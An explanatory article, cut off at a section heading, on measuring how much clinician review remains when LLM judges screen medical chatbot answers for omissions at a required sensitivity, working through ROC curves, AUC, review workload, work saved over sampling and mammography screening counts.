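# Clinician review workload at a required sensitivity: measuring AI judges that screen medical answers for omissions

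## AI judges as filters, and the vocabulary of diagnostic test accuracy

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score a piece of text or pass a verdict on it, usually text that another model wrote. Researchers adopted these judges as a cheap substitute for human graders, and some now consider using them to screen the answers that medical chatbots give to patients, so that clinicians have fewer to read. Most of the vocabulary for evaluating the judges comes from medicine, where researchers have long studied whether a blood test or a scan is good enough for a comparable job.

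Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his wife has shortness of breath and a fast heartbeat, only in the mornings, and asks whether these could be anxiety attacks. The chatbot says they could, discusses managing anxiety at length, and advises seeing a professional only late in the reply. Every sentence may be true, but the reply doesn't stress that she should be examined urgently, even though her symptoms can also point to an arrhythmia, heart failure or a thyroid disorder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange like this in the instructions for one of its LLM judges, as an example of an answer that deserves the worst score. When a judge is used as a filter, it reads the question and the reply and scores the reply for completeness. A low score sends this reply to a clinician, who would not have seen it if the score had been high.

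Omissions are hard for patients to catch. A patient can check a false statement against another source, but as DeLucia and colleagues point out, an answer that describes a drug's benefits correctly and leaves out a dangerous interaction gives the patient no sign that anything is missing, and so no reason to look elsewhere. AI judges may also find omissions hard to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written notes of medical consultations, suggests that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, since an omission has no text to point at. To find a gap, a reader has to work out what a full answer would contain and then compare. The reader can do this from the transcript for a consultation note, but has only the patient's question and general medical knowledge for a chatbot's answer. It is less clear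 that trained human reviewers share the difficulty. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, though the task differed from the one in their own study.

Health services want a filter because clinicians have little time to review answers. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, describe expert review as the accepted way to validate medical output from LLMs, but also as the bottleneck, because it is slow and expensive and cannot keep up with the volume of text. A busy service cannot review every answer, but omissions will reach patients if it reviews none. A filter that works would let clinicians catch omissions without reading everything. Whether AI judges can do this is in dispute. DeLucia and colleagues found that the judges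 they tested would have spared clinicians very little reading.

### What the judge scores

Most LLM judges in health care grade one output at a time against fixed criteria. Li and colleagues found this format in 42 of the 49 studies they reviewed, while a smaller number had the judge compare two outputs side by side. A filter needs the first format because each answer arrives alone, and someone has to decide from its score whether a clinician will read it.

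DeLucia and colleagues use all three common scoring formats. The coarsest is a three-point scale on which the judge answers the question "Does the answer omit any content it shouldn't?" The choices are yes, with great clinical significance (score 1); yes, with little clinical significance (score 2); and no (score 3). A harm-based rubric has five levels, from "High Harm Potential/Critical Omission" at 1 to "Robust/Anticipatory Completeness" at 5.

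The most fine-grained format is a checklist of required items. Clinicians list what an answer to each question must contain, or a model drafts the list after seeing a few examples. The judge then marks each item as met or not met, and the score is the fraction met. For example, an item might require an answer about iron tablets to warn of unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". Under DeLucia and colleagues' instructions, an answer that mentions only cramps still meets the item, because the named effects are examples.

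All of this depends on what "complete" means, and the literature has more than one definition. Some researchers measure how much of the content of a reference answer, written or approved by an expert, appears in the chatbot's answer. This is convenient on a benchmark, but a live service rarely has a reference answer. The alternative is to define completeness by clinical harm, so that an answer is incomplete if an omission could lead the patient to an unsafe decision or delay needed care.

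The two definitions can give different results for the same answer. A reply that omits half of a textbook explanation may be safe, while a reply that closely matches its model answer may lack a warning the patient needs because the model answer lacks it too. Suppose a patient asks whether uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, is an autoimmune disease. An answer that says it often is, but does not mention that many cases have no known cause, falls short of a good model answer. DeLucia and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate an omission of little clinical significance. The harm-based definition is the natural choice for a filter meant to protect patients, although someone still has to decide how serious a possible harm must be to count.

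### The two-by-two table

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies in medicine, calls the test under evaluation the index test and the thing it should detect the target condition. Here the index test is the LLM judge and the target condition is incompleteness, so a "positive" is a bad answer, one the judge has flagged as incomplete.

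Take 1,000 chatbot answers, 100 of them truly incomplete, and an invented judge that flags 360.

| | Truly incomplete | Truly complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Judge does not flag | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all answers that are truly incomplete, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which is called recall in machine learning, is the share of truly incomplete answers that the judge flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly complete answers that the judge does not flag, 630 of 900, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly complete answers that the judge flags, 270 of 900, or 30%, and it equals one minus the specificity.

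The positive predictive value (precision, in machine-learning papers) is the share of flagged answers that are truly incomplete. It is calculated along the row of the table instead of down the column, and here it is 90 of 360, or 25%. The other 270 flagged answers are false alarms, so a clinician working through this judge's flags would find that three in four were wrong. The false-positive rate is only 30% because its denominator is all the complete answers, including those the judge didn't flag.

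Predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. Write Se for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the standard formula, which in these symbols is

PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + f × (1 − π)).

With the numbers above, that is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. The paper also describes an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV screening test was repeatedly reactive. The test had a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But the probability that a female college student of that age had HIV was then about 0.0002, so even after the positive result it was only around 4%. Nearly all the positives in such a group come from people without the infection, because they far outnumber those who have it.

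Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this way, since each is a share within a single column. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that both still vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, so values measured in one setting may not hold in another. The same judge could easily have a higher sensitivity on answers that omit an obvious emergency warning than on answers that omit a rare drug interaction.

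### Thresholds, the ROC curve and AUC

The table above describes the judge at one threshold, the cutoff score for flagging an answer. Suppose the judge uses the five-level harm rubric, where low scores are suspicious, and its scores are distributed as follows.

| Score | Incomplete answers | Complete answers | Sensitivity if this score and all lower ones count as flags | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
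| 1 | 20 | 9 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 81 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 30 | 180 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 8 | 360 | 98% | 70% |
| 5 | 2 | 270 | 100% | 100% |

Flagging every answer scored 3 or below catches 90 incomplete answers and raises 270 false alarms, as in the earlier table. Flagging only those scored 2 or below reduces the false alarms to 90 but misses 40 incomplete answers.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything, with a point for each threshold in between. The curve of a judge that scored at random would follow the diagonal, because the judge would flag incomplete and complete answers at the same rate. A perfect judge's curve would go straight up the left side, reaching 100%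 sensitivity with no false positives. The invented judge's curve lies between these. It has only four points besides the corners because a five-level scale allows only four useful thresholds, and the three-point rating scale allows two.

AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete answer has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting half. The 100 incomplete and 900 complete answers make 90,000 such pairs. The invented judge gives the incomplete answer the lower score in 71,280 pairs, and the scores tie in 12,240. Adding half the ties gives 77,400 pairs out of 90,000, so the AUC is 0.86. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Ties matter more here than with most laboratory tests because a judge with only three or five possible scores gives many answers the same score.

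AUC is popular for comparing judges partly because it is calculated from the whole set of scores and doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a service that runs a filter has to choose one.

### Who decides what is truly incomplete

In these definitions, "truly" means according to the reference standard, the procedure whose result a study takes as the truth. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present, and reserve the term "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. For medical answers, the reference standard is usually a clinician's label or the combined labels of several clinicians.

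Accuracy studies ordinarily assume that the reference standard is close to the truth, but accuracy measures treat it as error-free, as Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook on reviewing diagnostic tests. Any disagreement between the test and the reference standard therefore counts as the test's mistake. If a judge flags a real omission that the clinician overlooked, the flag counts as a false positive. Strictly, then, a study of a single test measures how well that test agrees with the reference standard, as Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) put it in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

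A study should also apply the reference standard to every case, but a filter in routine use is designed so that clinicians read only the flagged answers. In the 360 flagged answers, they would find 90 that were incomplete, and could calculate the positive predictive value. The 10 incomplete answers that the filter missed would be among the 640 unread ones, so sensitivity and prevalence would be unknown. To estimate either, someone has to label at least a sample of the unflagged answers as well.

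The remaining assumption is that clinicians label the answers without seeing the judge's output. Completeness is partly a matter of opinion, and a clinician who has just read the judge's list of supposed gaps may well start to see them too. Reitsma and colleagues note that this knowledge can inflate a test's apparent accuracy, and that the risk is greater when the interpretation is more subjective. In the extreme case, which they call incorporation bias, the test's result is part of the evidence used to set the reference standard. Labels for medical answers can fail in any of these ways, with different effects on the measured accuracy.

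### Filtering and reordering

In this literature, "triage" refers to two different uses of a test. In radiology, one sort of triage software moves suspicious images up the queue. The US regulation for these products, as reproduced by FindLaw, specifies that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so a radiologist still reads every image. The benefit is speed, which *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* measures as time saved for patients who have the disease.

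The other kind of filter removes cases from the reader's workload. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* discusses "rule-out" software for breast screening, where more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer. Software that could identify the extremely low-risk ones would leave radiologists with fewer to interpret. An LLM judge that decides which chatbot answers a clinician reads is a filter of this kind.

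If a tool that only reorders answers gives an incomplete one a good score, a clinician still reads it, but later, whereas a filter that makes the same error removes the answer from review entirely. Whoever sets up a filter therefore has to fix the lowest tolerable sensitivity in advance, such as 90%, and then measure how much clinicians still have to read at the threshold that reaches it.

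## Computing the review workload, and why AUC does not determine it

At the threshold where it catches 90 of the 100 incomplete answers, the invented judge flags 360 answers out of 1,000. Its review workload, W, is therefore 36%. Two groups of answers make up that figure. Clinicians read the incomplete answers that the judge caught, which are a share π × Se of all answers, and they also read the complete answers that it flagged by mistake, which are a share (1 − π) × f. Adding the two gives

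W = π × Se + (1 − π) × f.

With 10% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, W = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36.

A service sets Se in advance, but f depends on the judge. It is the false-positive rate at the point where the ROC curve first reaches the required sensitivity. The service can also compute W without drawing a curve. It sorts the labelled answers from most to least suspicious, counts down the list until it has passed 90% of the incomplete ones, and divides that position by the length of the list. *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation* (Kusa, 2024), a thesis on software that screens research papers for systematic reviews, uses the same count to define how much reading a tool saves.

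The 36% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how low and how high it could have been. A perfect judge raises no false alarms, so f is 0, but clinicians still have to read the incomplete answers it catches. The workload is then W = π × Se, or 9% in the example. For a judge that scores at random, f equals Se, so W = Se, and clinicians have to read 90% of the answers to catch 90% of the omissions. A judge that is worse than random can push W higher still.

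The floor rises with prevalence, but the chance value does not change. In one of the datasets that DeLucia and colleagues used, 77% of the answers counted as incomplete, so even a perfect judge set to 90% sensitivity would leave clinicians 69% of the answers to read.

### Recovering the workload from published figures

Papers on AI judges seldom report W, but many give precision, sensitivity and prevalence, and those are enough. Precision is π × Se divided by W. Turned round, this is

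W = π × Se / precision.

For the invented judge, W = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Kusa lists the same formula under the name "depth for recall". Hospital researchers call the inverse of precision the number needed to evaluate (NNE), which is how many flagged cases a clinician looks at for each true one. The invented judge's NNE is 4, and W also equals π × Se × NNE.

*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, by Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, allows a check on real hospital data. NEWS2 is the early warning score that English hospitals must use. It turns a patient's vital signs into points and calls for urgent review at 5 or more. The study took the first score from each of 258,678 patient-days, and death or unplanned intensive care followed within 24 hours in 0.22% of cases. At the threshold of 5, the score had a sensitivity of 0.46 and an NNE of 52. Multiplying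 prevalence, sensitivity and NNE gives 0.0022 × 0.46 × 52 = 0.053, or 5.3 alerts per 100 patients per day, which matches the reported alert rate.

The recovered W applies at the sensitivity where the researchers measured the judge's precision, which may not be the required sensitivity. It is also sensitive to rounding. DeLucia and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini with the five-level harm rubric had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a precision of 0.35 on MedExpert, a set of 540 chatbot answers, 34% of which were incomplete according to clinicians' ratings. That gives W = 0.34 × 0.93 / 0.35, or about 90%, compared with 93% for a random judge. But a precision printed as 0.35 could be anything from 0.345 to 0.355, which puts W between 89% and 92%. Because precision is so close to prevalence here, the apparent saving over a random judge could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percentage points.

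### Equal AUC, different workload

Papers usually report AUC, but AUC does not determine W, even when prevalence and the required sensitivity are known. An example with two hypothetical judges proves this.

Suppose a judge's suspicion scores follow one bell curve (a normal distribution) among the complete answers and another among the incomplete ones. Its ROC curve then has what statisticians call the binormal form,

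Se = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(f)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The constant a is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the incomplete answers' scores. The constant b is the standard deviation among the complete answers divided by that among the incomplete ones. The area under such a curve is Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

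In this example, both judges have an AUC of 0.85. Since Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.036, a = 1.036 × √(1 + b²). One judge, the wide judge, has b = 0.5, so its scores for incomplete answers are spread twice as widely as its scores for complete ones. The other, the narrow judge, has b = 2, so its scores for incomplete answers are spread half as widely as its scores for complete ones. The required sensitivity is 90%, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282, so Φ⁻¹(f) = (1.282 − a) / b.

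| | Wide judge | Narrow judge |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 2 |
| a | 1.159 | 2.318 |
| Φ⁻¹(f) | (1.282 − 1.159) / 0.5 = 0.246 | (1.282 − 2.318) / 2 = −0.518 |
| f | 0.597 | 0.302 |
| W at 5% prevalence | 0.045 + 0.95 × 0.597 = 61.2% | 0.045 + 0.95 × 0.302 = 33.2% |

Of 1,000 answers, 50 are incomplete, and each judge catches 45 of them. Clinicians read 612 answers with the wide judge and 332 with the narrow one.

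The wide judge detects some omissions very well and others poorly. It scores many incomplete answers higher than almost all complete ones, but it gives some incomplete answers scores typical of complete answers. To catch enough of these, the service has to lower the threshold so far that it also flags many complete answers. At a low required sensitivity, the service doesn't need to catch them, and the wide judge leaves fewer answers to read than the narrow judge. If the service needed to catch only 60% of the omissions, the wide judge would leave about 6% of the answers to read and the narrow judge about 17%. The two curves cross at a sensitivity of 78%.

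AUC does not determine the workload even without the assumption of bell curves. Suppose only that a judge's ROC curve is concave, which means that each further step down its ranked list of answers never turns up omissions at a higher rate than the step before. If its AUC is 0.85, its false-positive rate at 90% sensitivity can lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.67. The worst case is a judge that identifies 70% of the incomplete answers with no false positives and ranks the rest of the answers at random. Its AUC is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. To reach 90% sensitivity, it must flag two-thirds of the randomly ranked answers, including two-thirds of all the complete ones. The best case is a judge with only two scores, which flags 90% of the incomplete answers and 20% of the complete ones, and has an AUC of (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. At 5% prevalence, an AUC of 0.85 is therefore compatible with any workload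 from 23.5% to 68%.

A model with a higher AUC can even create a heavier workload. Kusa compares two hypothetical models for screening research papers. The one with the higher AUC finds more than 60% of the relevant papers with few false positives, but passes 80% only when it lets through nearly all the irrelevant ones. The other does poorly at low false-positive rates but finds every relevant paper at a false-positive rate of 35%. Only the model with the lower AUC is useful to a reviewer who must find nearly all the relevant papers.

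### The argument over the C-statistic

In 2015, Romero-Brufau and colleagues argued against using AUC, also called the C-statistic, to evaluate hospital early warning scores. These scores try to predict which ward patients will deteriorate, which happens at a rate of about 0.02 per patient-day. Their main objection is that AUC does not account for prevalence, so it cannot be used to work out how many alerts staff will have to answer. At a prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 99%, lowering specificity from 99% to 96% cuts the positive predictive value from about two-thirds to one-third, but moves the point on the ROC curve by only 0.03. They also object that AUC combines performance over every cutoff, including those no hospital would use because of the false alarms.

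Their illustration compares two made-up scores, Red with an AUC of 0.93 and Blue with an AUC of 0.88. They prefer Blue, despite its lower AUC, because its workload is more manageable. At the cutoff they pick for Red, sensitivity is 85%, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) is about 11%, and staff would get 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. At the cutoff they pick for Blue, sensitivity is 70%, the positive predictive value is 30%, and staff would get six alerts a day.

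The example is weaker than the argument it supports. The formula for W roughly matches Red's alerts (0.02 × 0.85 / 0.11 is 15.5 per 100), but gives Blue 4.7 alerts instead of six. A more serious problem is that the example compares Red at 85% sensitivity with Blue at 70%, so Blue's workload is lighter partly because it catches fewer patients. A hospital that required 85% sensitivity would need to know Blue's alert rate at that level. The example does show that the score with the lower AUC can have the more attractive cutoff, which Romero-Brufau and colleagues correctly attribute to crossing ROC curves.

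In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), statisticians who study prediction models, reject the criticism that AUC is misleading when the event is rare. They say it measures only how well a model separates people with the event from people without it, and that critics fault it for not measuring something else. AUC is one of the few measures they recommend for every validation study. They also say that no AUC value makes a model "useful", whether the event is rare or common, and that a study needs a separate measure of clinical value.

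The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since neither thinks a hospital can use AUC to decide whether to switch a score on. AUC is still useful earlier, when a developer is comparing judges and nobody has fixed a required sensitivity. If one judge's ROC curve lies above another's at every point, that judge has the higher AUC and also the lower workload at every sensitivity and prevalence. If the curves cross, which judge has the lower workload depends on the required sensitivity, and AUC alone doesn't show whether they cross.

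Studies of early warning scores still rely mainly on AUC. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics*, reviewed 48 validation studies and found that 42 reported AUC. Only eight plotted an "efficiency curve", which shows the share of observations that would trigger an alert at each score, and so gives W at each threshold. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a scoping review that repeats Romero-Brufau and colleagues' objection, also found that AUC was the main measure in most of the studies it covered. For the English score, Pankhurst and colleagues calculated a C-statistic of 0.78 from the first scores of each day. A reader could not infer from that figure that, around the thresholds in use, every extra 10 percentage points of sensitivity doubled the number of alerts.

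### Partial AUC

One compromise is to measure the area under the ROC curve only within the strip where sensitivity is at least 90%, which is the part that matters for a filter. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this area is the average specificity over all required sensitivities from 90% to 100%.

The choice of region on the ROC curve can change a conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a study by Jiang and colleagues that compared a computer with radiologists at telling malignant from benign findings on mammograms. The difference in full AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the computer was significantly better when the comparison was restricted to sensitivities of 90% and above (p = 0.03).

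Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond validation loss*, also used partial area, but at the other end of the curve, because their project needed a specificity of at least 90%. They trained a neural network to recognise twin pregnancies from ultrasound sweeps and had to decide when to stop training. Full AUC levelled off around the 20th pass through the data and did not distinguish between later versions of the model. The partial area kept rising until the 39th pass, and plots of the scores confirmed that the later versions separated twins from single babies better.

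Partial AUC is still an average, however, and f can only rise as the required sensitivity rises. A workload calculated from the average over 90% to 100% sensitivity will therefore overstate the reading needed at 90%, often by a lot if the last few omissions are very hard to find. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUC for other reasons. They argue that it loses AUC's simple interpretation as a probability about random pairs, and that decision theory provides no basis for requiring a minimum sensitivity, because the same 90% can imply very different trade-offs.

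That second objection also applies to W at a required sensitivity, as the two artificial judges show. At 90% sensitivity and 5% prevalence, lowering the threshold slightly gives readers about 84 more false alarms for each extra omission caught with the wide judge, and about 19 with the narrow judge. A service that considers 84 false alarms too many for one omission should accept a lower sensitivity from the wide judge, but requiring 90% from every judge prevents that. W measures the review workload at a sensitivity that has already been chosen, and it can't show whether that choice was sensible.

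### Work saved over sampling, and the relative saving

The measure closest to W comes from citation screening, the stage of a systematic review in which researchers go through hundreds or thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. Cohen and colleagues introduced work saved over sampling (WSS) there in 2006, and by Kusa's count nearly 40 publications have used it. It is the share of papers that nobody has to read, minus the share that random selection would have spared at the same sensitivity:

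WSS = (TN + FN) / N − (1 − Se).

TN and FN are the true and false negatives, which together make up the unflagged papers, and N is the total number of papers. The unflagged share is 1 − W (some fields call this the caseload reduction), so the formula simplifies to WSS = Se − W. The invented judge leaves 64% of the answers unread, while random selection at the same sensitivity would leave 10%. Its WSS is therefore 0.64 − 0.10 = 0.54.

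Papers differ in whether WSS subtracts the work that screening in random order would save. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) subtracts it, but *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews* (2018) defines WSS at 95% sensitivity as only one minus the share of papers that people screen. The same tool scores 0.05 higher under the 2018 definition, so it is worth checking which definition each paper uses before comparing their figures.

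Substituting the formula for W gives WSS = (1 − π) × (Se − f). A perfect judge, with f = 0, reaches the maximum of (1 − π) × Se. This maximum depends on prevalence, so a WSS of 0.45 is nearly perfect on a dataset where half the papers are relevant but mediocre on one where 5% are. At 95% sensitivity, the formula gives maxima of 0.475 and 0.9025 for these two datasets. Kusa, Hanbury and Knoth (2022), in *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks*, give 0.45 and 0.9. These lower figures come from subtracting 0.05 from the share of irrelevant papers, which leaves out the relevant papers that the tool is allowed to miss and nobody reads. The maxima they list for individual datasets do count those papers, but only in whole numbers. For a review of antihistamines with 16 relevant papers out of 310, 5% of 16 is less than one paper, so the tool may miss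 none. The maximum is therefore 0.898, whereas the formula, which allows fractions of a paper, gives 0.901.

*An Analysis of Work Saved over Sampling* (Kusa, Lipani and colleagues, 2023) makes scores comparable by rescaling WSS so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. The worst result, with f = 1, is −(1 − π) × (1 − Se). Subtracting this from WSS gives (1 − π) × (1 − f). The difference between the best and worst results is (1 − π), and dividing by it leaves 1 − f, so the rescaled WSS is the true-negative rate, or specificity, at the required sensitivity.

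Averaging over datasets can rank models differently by WSS than by specificity, because WSS gives less weight to datasets with many relevant papers. Kusa's thesis compares seven published models on fifteen reviews of drug classes, and the models in fifth and sixth place by average WSS swap places when ranked by average specificity.

Specificity has an awkward zero point for a filter, since a random judge at 90% sensitivity already scores 10%. The relative saving avoids this by measuring how far a judge gets from the chance workload, Se, towards the perfect one, π × Se:

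relative saving = (Se − W) / (Se − π × Se) = (1 − π)(Se − f) / ((1 − π) × Se) = 1 − f/Se.

The factor (1 − π) cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the score does not depend on prevalence. A random judge scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The invented judge scores 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67, so it achieves two-thirds of the possible reduction in reading. Kusa derives the same quantity differently, as a "rectified" true-negative rate, except that models worse than chance all score 0.

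| | Formula | Invented judge, 10% prevalence | Wide judge, 5% | Narrow judge, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review workload | W | 36% | 61% | 33% |
| Caseload reduction | 1 − W | 64% | 39% | 67% |
| Number needed to evaluate | W / (π × Se) | 4.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| Work saved over sampling | Se − W | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| True-negative rate | 1 − f | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Relative saving | 1 − f/Se | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

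The invented judge and the narrow judge have nearly the same relative saving, but a clinician reads four flagged answers per omission with the invented judge and more than seven with the narrow judge, because omissions are half as common in the narrow judge's example. A service needs W or the NNE to plan its staffing. The relative saving is better for comparing judges tested on different datasets.

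Even when prevalence cancels out of the formula, f itself may differ between a dataset with many positives and one with few. Kusa, Peikos and colleagues (*Normalised Precision at Fixed Recall for Evaluating TAR*, 2024) ran 20 ranking methods on 100 systematic reviews and found that specificity at 95% sensitivity tended to be lower in reviews where a larger share of the papers was relevant (rank correlation −0.57). Precision at the same sensitivity rose with that share (rank correlation 0.74), as its formula suggests.

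### Scores with only a few levels

The calculations so far assume that some threshold gives exactly the required sensitivity. The invented judge's five-level scale has such a threshold only because the numbers were chosen to be convenient. Suppose its designers merge the five levels into three, combining 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

| Merged score | Sensitivity if this score and all lower ones count as flags | False-positive rate |
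|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 70% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

No threshold now gives 90%. Flagging only the lowest score catches too few omissions, and adding the middle score takes sensitivity straight to 98%.

If the service flags the whole middle level, W is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.70, or 73%. Clinicians then read twice as much as with the five-level scale, but they catch eight more omissions per 1,000 answers.

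Alternatively, it can break ties at random, flagging every answer with the lowest score and a random share of those at the middle level, just large enough to reach 90% sensitivity. That share is (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60), or 79%. The false-positive rate becomes 0.10 + 0.79 × 0.60, or 57%, and W is 61%. This result lies on the straight line between two neighbouring points on the ROC plot, and counting ties as half in the AUC is equivalent to measuring the area under such lines. Merging the levels lowers the judge's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80, but it raises the workload from 36% to at least 61%.

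In a clinic, random tie-breaking would mean that some answers are reviewed while others with the same score are not. It also reaches 90% sensitivity only on average. Flagging the whole level is easier to defend to a patient, but it can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the second-highest threshold reaches 85% sensitivity and the next level contains all the remaining answers. Flagging that level raises W to 100%, above the 90% of a random judge. A study should state which rule it used or give both figures.

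Scales this coarse are common. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) computes AUC from a model's stated confidence, which has three values, and calculates WSS by working down a list sorted into include, maybe and exclude. Unless the tool has a rule for ties, the order of papers within each group, and therefore the WSS, depends on the arbitrary order of the file. Even on a longer scale, workload can change sharply between nearby thresholds. For the English early warning score, Pankhurst and colleagues calculated that lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 would triple the alerts, from 4.1 to 12.3 per 100 patients per day, counting each patient's highest score of the day.

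Some LLM judges make little use of the levels on their scale. DeLucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.3-70B with the three-point scale on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. When only a score of 1 counted as a flag, the model caught just 4% of the incomplete answers. The only other threshold is to flag scores of both 1 and 2. If that doesn't reach 90% sensitivity either, a service that flags whole levels has to send every answer to a clinician.

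## How clinical screening studies choose a sensitivity and report the work that remains

Clinical researchers already set thresholds like these for software that reads mammograms and chest X-rays. Many publish the counts behind their percentages, so readers can calculate W even when a paper doesn't report it. Most of the filters below catch between 87% and 99% of their target cases and leave between a sixth and more than nine-tenths of all cases for people to handle.

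### Mammograms that no radiologist would read

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, by Bernstein and colleagues, gives the most detailed counts. They worked out what would happen if software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms by itself. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, to score 114,229 screening examinations performed at one San Francisco institution from 2006 to 2023. An examination counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 12 months, and as negative if 12 months of follow-up brought no diagnosis. There were 864 positives, or 0.76%. This is a stronger reference standard than a second opinion on the image, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed still counts if it was diagnosed within the year.

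The table below follows from their counts. Mammograms that score at or below the threshold go unread.

| Threshold | Cancers kept for reading | Sensitivity | W | Cancers lost that radiologists had caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 861 | 99.7% | 90.1% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 847 | 98.0% | 78.9% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 815 | 94.3% | 64.0% | 30 |
| 0.07 | 782 | 90.5% | 54.3% | 46 |
| 0.10 | 741 | 85.8% | 44.0% | 75 |
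| 0.20 | 641 | 74.2% | 25.4% | 141 |

A service that required 90% sensitivity would choose a threshold of 0.07, and its radiologists would still read 54% of the mammograms. As the threshold falls, each extra cancer kept requires more readings. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.07 adds 234 readings per extra cancer, while lowering it from 0.03 to 0.02 adds 911.

Bernstein and colleagues set the first of their two thresholds, 0.20, to maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They did not start from a required sensitivity. This common method gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity. Here, one point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and one point of specificity is about 1,134 mammograms without cancer, so maximising J in effect means accepting a missed cancer whenever that avoids more than about 131 needless readings.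 This threshold would spare radiologists 75% of their caseload and leave 223 cancers unread.

Their other threshold depends on a comparison with ordinary care. Radiologists had originally read all of these mammograms and recalled the patient in 716 of the 864 cancer cases (83%). They had also missed some of the cancers that the software would rule out. Bernstein and colleagues therefore define two rates. The gross false omission rate is the share of ruled-out examinations in which the patient had cancer. The net rate does not count cancers that radiologists had also missed. At the 0.20 threshold, the gross rate is 223 out of 85,220 (0.26%). Radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers, so the net rate is 141 out of 85,220 (0.17%).

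Both rates look reassuringly small, mainly because breast cancer is rare in a screening population. Ruling out mammograms at random would give a gross rate of only 0.76%. A service that saw only the 0.26% figure might not realise that the software had discarded a quarter of the cancers. But the distinction between gross and net rates is useful for any filter, including one for medical answers. If the reviewing clinician would have overlooked an omission anyway, the patient loses nothing when the filter lets that answer through.

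Radiologists who read fewer mammograms, with a higher proportion of cancers among them, may catch some cancers that they would otherwise have missed. To calculate the adjusted rate, Bernstein and colleagues assume a number of these extra catches and subtract it from the losses. At a threshold of 0.05, the software rules out 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, but it still sends them 129 that they had missed. If they now found 30% of those 129, they would gain about 39 cancers, which is more than the 30 lost. Under this assumption, software could handle 36% of the caseload with no overall increase in missed cancers.

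Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is purely illustrative. The conclusion is very sensitive to this figure. If radiologists found an extra 10%, the highest threshold with no net loss would be 0.03, and the saving would drop to 21%. If they found an extra 70%, the saving would rise to 53%. To learn the true figure, researchers would have to observe radiologists using the filter. The same change in reading habits could also lead to more unnecessary recalls.

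### A live trial with a simulated saving

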